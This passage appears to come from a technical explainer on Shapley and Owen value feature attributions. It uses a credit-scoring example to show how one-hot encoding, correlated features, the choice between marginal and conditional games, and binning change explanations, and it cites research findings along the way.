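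Even a discrepancy of this size can change which feature ranks highest. Suppose only 30% of applicants had a prior default and everything else stayed the same. With features as players, default would receive 5.6 and age band 5.2. With the columns of tree 1 as players, default would receive 5.13 and the age columns would receive 5.67 in total. A lender who has to name the main factor behind a score would name default in the first case and age band in the second.

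### Inputs that no applicant can have

Tree 1 splits on column c even though b = 1 already implies c = 0 for every real applicant. A learning algorithm could produce such a tree by splitting on c before b. If it split on b first, a further split on c would separate no training rows, and the result would be the simpler tree 2, which gives 12 if default = 1 and b = 1, whatever the value of c.

The two trees give the same prediction for every possible applicant and differ only when b and c are both 1. The marginal game still creates such inputs when it overwrites b in rows from band c. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, warn that changing indicator columns independently can activate several categories at once and may distort comparisons of attributions.

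| | Tree 1, Shapley | Tree 1, Owen | Tree 2, Shapley and Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | 3.67 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 4.67 | 4.5 | 6 |
| c | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0 |
| b and c together | 6.33 | 6 | 6 |

In tree 2, column c is a null player and the remaining two columns behave like the two original features. The summed Shapley value of the age band is therefore 6 for tree 2 but 6.33 for the other tree, even though both trees make the same prediction for every applicant. The Owen total is 6 for both trees.

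The split inside the group is less reliable. The Owen value of column b is 4.5 in tree 1 and 6 in tree 2, and the data give no reason to prefer either number, because no applicant is in two bands at once.

Suppose a more extreme model gives 120 to any input with a prior default and both band b and band c, and otherwise agrees with tree 1. No real person is in both bands, so all real scores stay the same, but the Shapley values become 7 for default, 18 for b and −15 for c. The age columns now sum to 3, so default now ranks above age band. The Owen total for the age band is still 6, made up of 19.5 for b and −13.5 for c.

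A tree fitted to data would not normally have a leaf that no training row reaches. But a neural network or a regression with interaction terms returns an output for every combination of column values, and training does not check the outputs for impossible combinations. Someone who wanted to hide a feature's role could set those outputs deliberately. An analyst can rule out their influence by reporting only the total for the feature.

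### Why the Owen values add up correctly

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves in an appendix that the agreement in the example holds in general. The proof starts with a model f of the original features and a model f̃ of the encoded columns. The two must give the same output whenever the columns form a valid code, but f̃ can take any value on other inputs. Trees 1 and 2 are both versions of f̃ for the same f.

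The main step concerns the quotient game, in which all the columns of a feature join together. Take any set S of original features. To compute its worth, the analyst gives the columns of those features the applicant's values and leaves every other column as it is in the background row. Each feature's columns then come entirely from the applicant or entirely from one background row, so they always form a valid code. It follows that

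v(S) in the game of f = v(all columns of the features in S) in the game of f̃

for every S. The quotient game of the columns is thus the same game as the one with the original features as players. In the example, the worths for none, default, b and c, and all three columns are 2, 4, 6 and 12, as they were before the encoding.

Proposition B.13 combines this result with the quotient game property of the Owen value. If K_i is the set of columns that encode feature i, then

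φ_i = Σ_{j ∈ K_i} Ow_j

where φ_i comes from the marginal game of the original features, and the Owen values come from the marginal game of the columns, with one group per feature. The equality holds for all inputs except possibly a set with probability zero. The appendix states it for the full set of indicator columns, but the argument also covers encodings that drop one column, because a row of zeros is then a valid code.

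The appendix calls it a "common misconception" that one should add up the columns' Shapley values, and names the Owen value as the correct tool. But the two-step Shapley value would pass the same test, because the proof uses only the Owen value's group totals. The proposition also places no condition on how the total is divided among the columns, so the splits of 4.5 and 1.5 for tree 1 and 6 and 0 for tree 2 are both consistent with it.

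The same appendix extends the result to rules other than the Shapley value, including the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to all coalitions a player can join. To recover a categorical feature's Banzhaf value from its columns, the analyst applies Banzhaf weights between groups and Shapley weights within them. The Shapley weights ensure that the columns' shares add up to the feature's Banzhaf value.

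### Treating the columns as a coalition

An earlier paper reached a similar result without the Owen value. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, define the value of a whole set of columns C by letting it join as one player:

φ_C = 1/(p − |C| + 1) × Σ_S [ v(S ∪ C) − v(S) ] / binom(p − |C|, |S|)

Here p is the number of columns, S runs over all sets of columns outside C, and binom(p − |C|, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. If C contains a single column, the formula reduces to the ordinary Shapley value.

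Their Proposition 2.1 considers a model with one numeric feature X and one categorical feature Y, where Y has K levels stored in K − 1 indicator columns. If C contains all of these columns, φ_C equals the Shapley value of Y in the original model. The Shapley value of X also matches the original, provided the columns of Y enter as one player.

The proof uses only four worths: those of no features, X alone, Y alone, and both together. Knowing all the indicator columns is the same as knowing the level, so encoding doesn't change these worths. For the age band in the running example, the formula gives [(6 − 2) + (12 − 4)] / 2 = 6.

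The statement about X is useful because X can have two different values in the encoded model. In the example, X is Default, whose value is 3.67 when b and c are separate players and 4 when they are one player. Amoukou and colleagues recommend treating them as one player because this gives the same value as the original model. For the same reason, they object to summing, which gives wrong values for every feature, not just the categorical one.

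The paper defines the encoded model on every input by setting its output to 0 whenever more than one indicator column is 1. Tree 1 follows this convention. In the marginal game, the convention affects the sum of the columns' Shapley values, as the comparison with tree 2 showed, but not φ_C. In the conditional game, it has no effect because impossible rows have probability zero.

The formula for φ_C can give the wrong values when a model has several categorical features, because it treats every column outside C as a separate player. Suppose the applicant differs from a background row in two age columns and two region columns, and the score rises from 0 to 12 only when all four have the applicant's values. If the analyst groups the age columns but leaves the region columns separate, there are three players and age receives 4. Region also receives 4 when its columns are grouped and the age columns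 are separate, so the two features account for only 8 of the 12 points. Each feature receives the correct value of 6 only if both pairs of columns are grouped at the same time.

### Getting the total without a split

Since the division among indicator columns has little meaning, an analyst can skip it and compute only the group Shapley value. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) propose this in *groupShapley* for any partition of the features, mainly to make explanations of models with many features shorter and faster to compute. All groups are players at once, which avoids the problem with age and region. Jullum and colleagues also mention applying the method to indicator columns by grouping the columns of each categorical feature, which gives the feature a single value. In the running example, these values are 4 for default and 6 for age band in both trees.

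They call the alternative, adding up the Shapley values afterwards, "post-grouped Shapley", and see no reason to prefer it. The sums do not generally equal the Shapley values of the quotient game, and they take longer to compute. With 50 columns in five groups, the formula for each column's value has 2⁴⁹ terms, while the formula for each group's value has 2⁴.

Another way to obtain the total is to apply the explainer to the original features instead of the indicator columns. Hwang and colleagues write the model as f(x) = g(T(x)), where T is the preprocessing step that creates the indicator columns and g is the model trained on them. To explain f, the explainer replaces one category with another in the original table. T then encodes the result, so every row that reaches g has a valid code for each feature.

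*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses this design for a random forest trained on the Adult dataset, a 1994 US census extract used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The forest takes 106 columns as input, but the explainer works with only 12 features. If the explainer had used the columns instead, occupation alone would have received 15 attributions, and a ranking of the columns would not have corresponded to anything a reader would interpret.

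Hiding the encoding still allows some impossible inputs. To save time, analysts often replace the background data with a few averaged rows. The explainer in Patel's study stores each category as an integer code, and averaging can produce fractions that match no category. The encoder then sets all of that feature's indicator columns to zero, so a row might describe a person with no occupation, for example. Patel used 40 real training rows instead. Hwang and colleagues tested averaged rows but rounded each entry to the nearest value observed for that feature. This gives valid codes, but the combination of values may not match any real person.

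The pipeline approach works with any model, but a black-box explainer cannot use shortcuts based on a tree's structure. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) presents Partition-TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses that structure to compute group Shapley values for the marginal game directly from the tree's columns. It compares the applicant with one background row at a time and follows the paths on which the two could reach different leaves. For each leaf, it keeps one list of features for which only the applicant's value fits the path and another of features for which only the background value does.

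The two lists determine which mixtures of the applicant and the background row reach the leaf. If a feature is on both lists, no valid mixture reaches it, because some of the feature's columns would have to come from the applicant and others from the background row. The algorithm therefore gives the leaf no weight. For example, when it compares the applicant in band b with a background row in band c, any leaf that requires b = c = 1 has age on both lists, so a score of 120 at that leaf would not affect the result.

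For the leaf with value 12 in tree 1 and a background row with no default and band c, the applicant's list contains default and age, and each feature receives 6. An algorithm that listed columns instead of features would list default, b and c, and give each column 4.

All these methods give the same total because they all treat the original features as the players. *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features*, an issue filed for the Python model-explanation library Alibi, likewise says that two of them, grouping the columns and including the preprocessor in the model, should give the same result. It also says that summing the columns' values is "not correct" because the sums do not converge to the true values, and proposes removing that option.

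### When adding up the columns is harmless

The sum is exact if the encoding drops one level and the applicant belongs to that level. In the comparison with single background rows, the problem arose when a person differed from the applicant in more columns than features, which cannot happen in this case.

Suppose the applicant has a prior default but is in band a, so b = 0 and c = 0. Among the age columns, a background row from band b differs from the applicant only in column b, and a row from band c differs only in column c. Since at most one age column differs in each comparison, changing that column has exactly the same effect as changing the whole feature. In tree 1, the Shapley values are 1 for default, −3 for b and 0 for c. The age columns sum to −3, the same value that age band had as a single feature.

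If a model has several categorical features, this argument holds only if the applicant is at the dropped level of each one that occupies more than one column. Otherwise, a feature at another level can receive too large or too small a share and change the values of all the other features. A feature with only two levels never causes this problem if the encoding drops one, because it then has a single column.

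The sum can therefore be exact for one applicant and wrong for another, depending on which level the encoder drops. If the lender had dropped band b instead of band a, the age columns of the applicant with a score of 12 would have summed to 6. But changing the dropped level only moves the problem to the applicants in band a.

The sum is also exact for every applicant if the model is additive in its columns, as in a linear regression without interactions, because each column then contributes the same amount whatever order the columns are added in. Logistic regression is additive when the output is the log-odds but not when it is a probability, so the sum is guaranteed to be exact only for log-odds.

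In the marginal game, the two totals agree if the model is additive across features, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each use only one feature's group of columns. The columns within a group may interact with each other. Jullum and colleagues prove the same result for the conditional game (Theorem 2.2), but they also assume that the groups are statistically independent. The marginal game does not need this assumption, because a group that a function does not use is always a null player in that function's game.

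Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. By the dividend formula, interactions between only two columns cannot create a difference in the marginal game. In Tree 2, for example, default and b interact, but the sum is still correct. The same applies to any sum of trees that use at most two different columns on each path. The simplest case in which the sum can be wrong is an interaction among three columns, two of which belong to the same feature, as in Tree 1.

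A simulation by Jullum and colleagues partly supports this analysis. They used ten normally distributed features, computed the conditional game from the known distribution, and compared the two kinds of total for 100 observations. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model did not increase the gap, but stronger correlation between the features did.

A second model combined cosines with nonlinear interactions between pairs of features. When the features in a pair came from different groups, there was a large gap even at zero correlation. Pairwise interactions cannot explain this gap, because each pair's dividend is split equally whether the players are features or groups. The worths were estimated from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error in the nonlinear terms may explain it. The theorem is therefore a better guide to when the sum is safe to use than this part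 of the simulation.

The additive case may also explain why some software documentation treats summing as equivalent to the other methods. Seldon, which publishes Alibi's documentation, states in a guide that grouping the columns, summing their values and including the preprocessor "give the same results" in its example with the Adult data. In a related example, Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP* drops the first level of each categorical feature so that readers can interpret the model's coefficients, as is common with linear models. Agreement in such an example would not show that summing also works for a random forest.

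### How much the sum changed explanations in experiments

Amoukou and colleagues measured the difference in a toy model with one categorical feature and three numeric ones. The model is linear in the numeric features, but their coefficients depend on the category. The coefficients are 1, 3 and 5 in category a, −5, −10 and −8 in category b, and 6, 1 and 0 in category c. The category therefore interacts with all three numeric features and can reverse the direction of their effects.

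For the observation examined, the sign of the category's summed value depended on whether the encoding kept all the indicator columns or dropped one, and it often differed from the sign of the category's true Shapley value. The Shapley values of the numeric features also changed considerably. Varying one numeric feature over 100 points revealed large differences that followed no simple pattern, so the error would be hard to predict or correct in practice.

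A revised version of the work appeared at a conference the following year. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, restrict their analysis to the conditional game and state the result about categorical features as Proposition 2.2. The toy example uses a new observation in category a, with numeric values 0.35, −1.61 and −0.11. The coefficients give a model output of −5.03 for this observation, which would be 15.23 in category b and 0.49 in category c. The sign changes appear here too.

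The conference version also extends the comparison to 1,000 new observations. For almost all of them, the differences could be very large, and dropping a column gave much worse results than keeping every column. However, the error measure exaggerates some of these differences. It divides each feature's error by the size of its true Shapley value before summing, so a small error counts heavily when the true value is close to zero.

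For their experiment with real data, Amoukou and colleagues used the Adult dataset, kept four categorical features (marital status, type of employer, race and education), and trained a random forest with a test accuracy of 86%. They compared each feature's summed column values with the value of its columns treated as a coalition. For one married local-government employee whose schooling had ended between first and fourth grade, education was important according to the sum but not the coalition value. The order of the features differed between the two methods for 10% of 5,000 randomly chosen people. The supplement to the conference version reports the same figure.

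The 2021 preprint obtained this 10% difference with the original TreeSHAP algorithm, which fills in absent features using the number of training rows in each branch of a tree. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* shows that the resulting game estimates neither the marginal nor the conditional game, even with very large datasets, so the 10% applies to neither. The figure also comes from a single forest in which all four features are categorical, and according to the preprint, the difference could be larger or smaller with other data.

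## Correlated and interdependent features

The indicator columns of one feature depend on each other completely, since a 1 in one column forces a 0 in all the others. Ordinary features are often related too, though less strictly, and some researchers propose grouping them as well. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* mentions the suggestion to group dependent features and compute Owen values to bridge the gap between the marginal and conditional games. Grouping does have some provable benefits when features are correlated, but the common claim that Owen values "account for" correlation is wrong if taken literally.

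### Dependence, interaction and grouping

Two features are dependent if knowing the value of one changes the distribution of the other. Dependence is a property of the population, regardless of the model. Two features interact in a model if the effect of changing one on the model's output depends on the value of the other. The analyst decides which features to group together.

Two features can be correlated, interact in the model, or be grouped by the analyst, and none of these implies any of the others. In the running example, default and age band interact but are independent. In a linear model, income and savings may be strongly correlated but never interact. An analyst can group the features in either pair or keep them separate.

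The partition determines which joining orders the Owen value averages over. It has no effect on v(S), the worth of a coalition, so any allowance for correlation has to come from the choice of game. To see this, suppose again that three quarters of the applicants in band b have a prior default, while the overall rate is one half. The average score is now 3, and the worths are:

| Known features | Marginal game | Conditional game |
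|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Default | 4 | 6 |
| Age band | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

Default and age band receive 3.5 and 5.5 in the marginal game, and 3 and 6 in the conditional game. If the lender stores the age band in two indicator columns and groups them, the Owen totals in the marginal game are again 3.5 and 5.5. Grouping removes the effect of the encoding, but the marginal game still pairs band b with the default rate of the whole population, so an analyst who wants 3 and 6 has to use the conditional game.

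The features do not interact in the marginal game of a linear model, so each feature's Owen value equals its Shapley value for every partition, however strongly the features are correlated.

Grouping changes which coalitions matter. Suppose people who miss a rent payment nearly always miss a card payment too. The Shapley values in the marginal game depend on the model's output for many inputs where only one of the two was missed. The group total for payment history does not, because both columns come from the applicant or both come from the same background row. But if missed payments tend to go with low income, the total still depends on unlikely combinations of one person's payment history with another person's income. Dividing the total between the two payment columns also requires separating them, so this step again uses the model's output for unlikely payment histories.

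### A linear model in both games

Take a model f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and write μ₁ and μ₂ for the averages of the two features. In the marginal game,

φ₁ = β₁(x₁ − μ₁) and φ₂ = β₂(x₂ − μ₂)

In the conditional game, the first feature receives

φ₁ = β₁(x₁ − μ₁) + ½ [ β₂(E[X₂ | x₁] − μ₂) − β₁(E[X₁ | x₂] − μ₁) ]

and the second receives β₂(x₂ − μ₂) minus the same correction. The first term in the square brackets is what x₁ reveals about the contribution of the second feature, and the other term is what x₂ reveals about the contribution of the first. Half the difference moves from one feature to the other. If the features are independent, both terms are zero.

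Now let β₁ = 10 and β₂ = 0, so the model ignores the second feature. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and the person has a value of 1 for both. The marginal game gives 10 to the first feature and 0 to the second. In the conditional game, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of the first feature to 0.8 and the expected output to 8. Half of this 8 goes to the second feature, so the attributions are 6 and 4.

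### Which game to use

The main objection to the conditional game is that it gives 4 points to a feature the model doesn't use. If a lender named that feature as a reason for a decision, the applicant could correct it on the form and the score would stay the same. Researchers once treated the marginal game as an easy approximation to the conditional one, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi, and separately Janzing and colleagues, argued that the marginal game may be the better choice because it always gives an unused feature zero. In the conditional game, a feature may receive credit for the output of a tree that doesn't contain it, so an analyst who explains an ensemble tree by tree cannot leave such features out.

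The main objection to the marginal game is that it evaluates the model on implausible inputs. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *shapr*, a software package for conditional Shapley values, argue that the model's output has little practical relevance for implausible feature combinations absent from the training data. The earlier model is an extreme case. It gave 120 to anyone with a prior default who was in two age bands at once, which is impossible, yet that score affects the marginal attributions, though not the conditional ones.

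The conditional game is also more closely connected to the outcome that the model predicts. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that if the outcome equals f(X) plus noise independent of the features, the conditional attributions of the model and of the outcome are identical. Under that assumption, a medical researcher could use conditional attributions to study a disease as well as the model that predicts it.

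Chen and colleagues describe the choice as one between attributions that are "true to the model" and attributions that are "true to the data", and argue that neither game is right in general. Miroshnikov and colleagues likewise suggest the conditional game for scientific questions and the marginal game when the model itself needs explaining. A lender's notice to a declined applicant is an example of the second case, since the model produced the score. An auditor might prefer the conditional game to check whether scores carry information about a characteristic the model does not use directly.

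Neither game shows what would happen if a person's circumstances changed. To work that out, the analyst needs to know why the features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the conditional expectations in the linear formula with expectations after an intervention on the known feature. The resulting values equal the marginal values if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional values if the two features influence each other in a cycle. In the example with coefficients 10 and 0, the unused feature would still get 4 points if it caused the used feature, but 0 if the used feature caused it. The ordinary conditional values are 6 and 4 in all these cases because they depend only on the observed distribution.

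### Indicator columns in the conditional game

In the original running example, default and age band are independent, and the age band occupies columns b and c. The applicant's row is default = 1, b = 1, c = 0. For any set of known columns, exactly one of the background rows that match the applicant on those columns scores 12, so the set's worth in the conditional game is 12 divided by the number of matching rows.

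| Known columns | Rows that agree | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| default | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 6 |
| c | 4 | 3 |
| default and b | 1 | 12 |
| default and c | 2 | 6 |
| b and c | 2 | 6 |
| All three | 1 | 12 |

The attributions are:

| Player | Shapley value | Owen value with b and c grouped |
|---|---|---|
| default | 4.17 | 4 |
| b | 5.17 | 5.25 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| b and c together | 5.83 | 6 |

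Conditioning removes the impossible inputs, but summing the column values still gives the wrong total for the feature. The age columns sum to 5.83, whereas age band as a single feature receives 6. The sum is too low by a sixth of a point here, whereas it was too high by a third in the marginal game of tree 1.

The sign changes because columns b and c now contain overlapping information. Default and c together have a dividend of 1, since ruling out band c makes a prior default more informative. Once b is known, c adds nothing, so the three columns have a joint dividend of −1 that cancels the double counting. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of that −1 to the age columns, and the Owen value assigns them half.

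Dropping the applicant's own level from the encoding does not help either, although it makes the sum exact in the marginal game. If the lender stored the age band in columns a and c, the applicant would have a 0 in both. The conditional Shapley values of the two columns would sum to 6.33, and default would receive 3.67. The Owen total would still be 6.

Trees 1 and 2 agree on every applicant's score, but the Owen values of b and c differ between them in the marginal game. In the conditional game, both trees give 5.25 for b and 0.75 for c. However, column c then receives credit in tree 2, which never uses it. The split also still depends on the encoding, since encoding the feature with columns a and c instead would give each column 3.

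### Why marginal explanations can be unstable

The disagreement between trees 1 and 2 is an example of a general problem that Miroshnikov and colleagues analyze. They treat an explanation method as a function that takes a model and returns attributions, and they ask whether two models with similar predictions always receive similar attributions. They measure how much the models differ by the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the real distribution of the data.

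In the conditional game, the root-mean-square difference between two models' Shapley attributions, taken over all features together, is never larger than the difference between their predictions. In the marginal game, a similar guarantee holds only if the distance between models also counts differences between their outputs on artificial rows, which combine some features from one person with the remaining features from another. Two models can agree on all real people and still differ on these rows.

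One of their examples has two features that are nearly equal, because each is the same hidden quantity plus a little noise, and a third feature that is independent of both. The models are

f_α(x) = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃

for α between 0 and 1. All of them make almost the same predictions, since moving weight from x₁ to x₂ hardly matters when the two are nearly equal. For a person with x₁ and x₂ both close to 1, and all averages at zero, the attributions of these two features are approximately:

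| Model | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| α = 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

A lender who retrained a model on similar data could move from the first row to the second. Applicants would then receive different explanations for scores that had barely changed.

The attributions can even grow while the predictions shrink, as when the output is (x₁ − x₂)/√δ, where δ is the standard deviation of the noise. With δ = 0.01, the output is 10(x₁ − x₂) and has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, but someone with both features near 1 receives marginal attributions of about 10 and −10. As δ approaches zero, the predictions shrink toward zero and the attributions increase without limit.

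Miroshnikov and colleagues give general conditions for such failures. If mixing different people's features creates combinations with zero probability in the data, models that agree on all real inputs can have different marginal attributions. Indicator columns have this problem. Even if every combination is possible, the attributions can be arbitrarily sensitive to small changes in predictions when some ranges of two features occur together far less often than they would under independence. If the features are categorical with finitely many levels and every combination occurs, the sensitivity is bounded, but rare combinations can make the bound large.

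Instability in this sense is acceptable when the goal is to explain one particular model. The model with α = 1 ignores x₂, and its attributions should show that. The instability is a problem if the reader takes the attributions as information about the applicants, or expects two nearly equivalent models to have the same attributions.

### What grouping by dependence guarantees

In the example with f_α, the total for x₁ and x₂ is close to 2 in every cell of the table. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups that are statistically independent of each other, however strongly the features within each group depend on one another. The known groups then carry no information about an unknown group, so filling in its values from the whole population or from similar people gives the same average. The marginal and conditional quotient games are therefore identical. Their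 group values are stable in the real-data sense, and the Owen values within each group sum to that group's value in both games.

For summed Shapley values, independent groups are not enough, and the model must also be additive across groups. A model with output x₂x₃ shows why. The groups are {1,2} and {3}, all features have mean zero, and features 1 and 2 depend on each other but not on feature 3. Suppose x₂ = 6 and x₃ = 2, and the expected value of feature 2 given x₁ is 3. The output of 12 divides as follows:

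| Rule and game | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 1 and 2 together | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, marginal | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley, conditional | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Owen, marginal | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Owen, conditional | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

The model never uses feature 1 and has no three-way interaction, yet the summed Shapley values in the conditional game are 5 and 7 instead of 6 and 6. This error requires both dependence within the group and interaction across groups. Feature 1 would be irrelevant in both games without the dependence, and the model would be additive without the interaction, which would make the sums correct.

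In the table, the Owen totals are the same in both games, but the values of features 1 and 2 differ. Miroshnikov and colleagues guarantee stable marginal values for an individual feature only if it is alone in its group or the features in its group are independent of each other. Groups formed because their features are dependent normally fail the second condition, so the guarantee covers their totals but not how those totals are divided among the features.

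If the groups are dependent, the two games can give different group totals too, as they did when three quarters of band b had a prior default. The difference is small when the dependence is weak. Coarser partitions create fewer kinds of artificial rows, so the marginal totals are less sensitive to the model's behaviour outside the data. With all features in one group, no artificial rows remain, but the explanation is a single number, the prediction minus the average.

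Totals also keep a contribution from being diluted across near-duplicate features, which happens in the conditional game too. If a model uses n nearly identical features and its output changes smoothly, each one receives about 1/n of the difference between the prediction and the average. Suppose payment history contributes 10 points through ten nearly identical columns, and an independent income feature contributes 2 points. Each payment column gets about 1 point, so income ranks first in a list of columns. Owen values for the columns also divide the 10 points among the ten columns, so they would not change this ranking, and the analyst has to report the total for payment history.

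### Estimating the conditional game from mixed data

The running example needs only six rows, so an analyst can compute conditional averages by counting. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues describe software that offers the same method for tables whose features are all categorical with few levels. With more features, most combinations have few or no matching rows. If some features are numeric, exact matches may not exist.

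In *Explaining Predictive Models with Mixed Features Using Shapley Values*, Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020) estimate the missing distributions with conditional inference trees. They fit one tree per coalition, using the known features to predict all the absent ones jointly. At each node, the algorithm tests whether the absent features are independent of the known ones. If it cannot reject independence, it stops splitting. Otherwise it splits on the known feature with the strongest evidence of dependence. The analyst then finds the leaf that contains the applicant, draws values for the absent features from the training rows in that leaf, and averages the model's outputs.

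The trees accept categories directly, so indicator columns are unnecessary. A tree that finds no dependence has a single leaf and draws from all the training rows, as the marginal game does. A leaf can still contain people who differ from the applicant on the known features, so some unlikely combinations may remain.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the method on simulated categorical features, which they created by cutting correlated normal variables into ranges. The models were linear, with 1,000 training rows. With four features of three levels each, the mean absolute errors were:

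| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on the original categories | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Trees on indicator columns | 0.023 | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| Assuming independence | 0.022 | 0.152 | 0.285 |

The errors measure the distance from the true conditional Shapley values, so the last row shows how far apart the two games are but is little help in deciding which one an analyst should prefer. Some of the difference in error between the first two rows may come from the way Redelmeier and colleagues calculated each feature's value from the indicator columns. They added up the columns' Shapley values, and the running example shows that this sum can be wrong in the conditional game even with perfect estimates.

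The paper states that trees on the original categories always beat the methods that need indicator columns, if only marginally, but its results include exceptions. With three features of four levels and a correlation of 0.1, for instance, trees had an error of 0.033 on the original categories and 0.024 on indicator columns. The speed advantage is clearer. With four features of three levels, explaining one prediction took 0.05 seconds with the original categories and 0.84 seconds with indicator columns.

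In a second simulation with two categorical and two continuous features, a method that assumes normally distributed data did better at moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.3, its error was 0.066, compared with 0.107 for the trees and 0.218 when the features were assumed to be independent. At 0.9, the trees had the lowest error, 0.092, while the method that assumes normality had 0.242.

Redelmeier and colleagues also explained 100 predictions of a credit model with 23 features, two of them categorical. All but one of the features were strongly correlated with at least one other. For six features, the independence method gave most people values very close to zero, while the trees did not. They suspect that the independence method failed to account for dependence. But the values would also be near zero if the model hardly used those features, and they would then be correct for the marginal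 game.

They then added up the values within ten groups of features defined by another research team, and ranked the groups for a few customers. In some cases, the independence method matched that team's ranking and the trees did not. In each of these cases, the group in question had a feature that was highly correlated with a feature in another group. The comparison is small and informal, but it fits the theory, since dependence across groups can make the two games' totals differ.

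Fitting a separate tree for each coalition becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues describe one alternative, a variational autoencoder, which is a neural network trained to fill in missing values for all coalitions at once. Another alternative is to train a regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone, which avoids modelling the absent features. With squared error as the loss, this regression estimates v(S) directly.

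*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN for these regressions. TabPFN is a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Since the true attributions are unknown for real data, Olsen and Christensen compare methods by the mean squared difference between the prediction and the estimated v(S). A lower value indicates a better estimate of the conditional game, but the lowest achievable value is unknown, so the measure can only rank methods.

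On a table of abalone measurements with eight features of mixed types, the best TabPFN version scored 1.142, the autoencoder 1.180 and the independence method 9.144. The autoencoder took roughly 12 hours and TabPFN took 4 minutes, although TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the autoencoder did not. On the Adult census data, with 14 features and 16,384 coalitions, TabPFN scored 0.029, slightly worse than the 0.026 of regressions that used boosted trees. Olsen and Christensen expected this because the model being explained was also an ensemble of boosted trees, and regressions tend to work best when they resemble that model.

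An analyst who needs only group totals can avoid most of this work. Dividing the Adult features into five groups would reduce the number of worths from 16,384 to 32. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) similarly simplifies estimation for medical data that combine many gene measurements with features such as gender and disease state. Its method first condenses the genes into a few summary scores, because modelling the dependence among all the features directly would require careful tuning. Some methods for quantifying the uncertainty of such estimates do not extend to mixed data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), for example, assumes that every feature is continuous.

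## Binning numbers and merging categories

Binning can change an explanation in two ways. It discards information, because all values in the same range receive the same code. It also adds players if each range gets its own indicator column. Grouping the columns under the Owen value removes the effect of the extra players but cannot restore the lost information.

*Explainable Federated Learning for U.S. State-Level Financial Distress Modeling* (2025) suggests that Owen values can be a better indicator than SHAP values for "binned categorical data", such as combined gender and age bins. This claim is limited because the Owen total for such a feature is still only the total for its binned version.

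### Why analysts bin numbers

Binning is standard in credit scoring. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) describes the traditional scorecard, which assigns points to each range of each feature and adds up an applicant's points. Binning keeps a feature's behaviour stable over time, makes the scorecard easier to interpret and prepares the feature for logistic regression. In one example, a monthly income of up to 3,000 gets −4 points, 3,000 to 5,000 gets −3, and 5,000 to 7,000 gets 0. Applicants with incomes of 5,100 and 6,900 therefore get the same points, while an applicant with 4,900 gets 3 fewer.

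By convention, each bin must hold at least 5% of applicants and include both defaults and non-defaults, and risk must rise or fall steadily from bin to bin. These rules still allow different boundaries. Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards from the same data, one with bins from a decision tree and one with boundaries set by hand, and used a different feature selection procedure for each. The scorecards had AUROCs of 0.852 and 0.850, where AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Comparing accuracy may therefore help little in choosing boundaries, even though the boundaries determine which applicants receive the same points.

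Scorecard developers usually replace each bin with its weight of evidence, a number that compares how common the bin is among defaulters and non-defaulters. Income then stays in one column, so binning discards information without adding players. Because the score is a sum over features, the Shapley and Owen values of income, measured in points, both equal the applicant's income points minus the average income points.

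Medical researchers often bin numbers too. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for such researchers, advises against binning because it reduces information and statistical power. The systematic review *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* found that 67 of 118 studies had binned at least one continuous predictor. Of these studies, 40 used only two categories, and 56 gave no reason for binning.

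*Overcoming the pitfalls of categorizing continuous variables in ecology, evolution and behaviour* tested the effect of binning on simulated data. A model with the original number fitted better and explained more of the variation than models with any of three binned versions. The simulated relationship was linear, which favours the original number, so binning could do less harm when the relationship changes in steps.

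### What a bin does to an attribution

Suppose a score rises by 0.1 for each year of age, and age does not interact with any other feature. The ages 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 are equally likely, so the average age is 40 and the attribution to age in the marginal game is 0.1 × (age − 40).

An analyst now represents every age under 45 by 30 and every other age by 55, the average ages in the two bins. A second analyst puts the boundary at 35 instead and uses 25 and 50. The average age is still 40 in both cases, and the attributions are:

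| Age | Exact age | Boundary at 45 | Boundary at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 30 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 60 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

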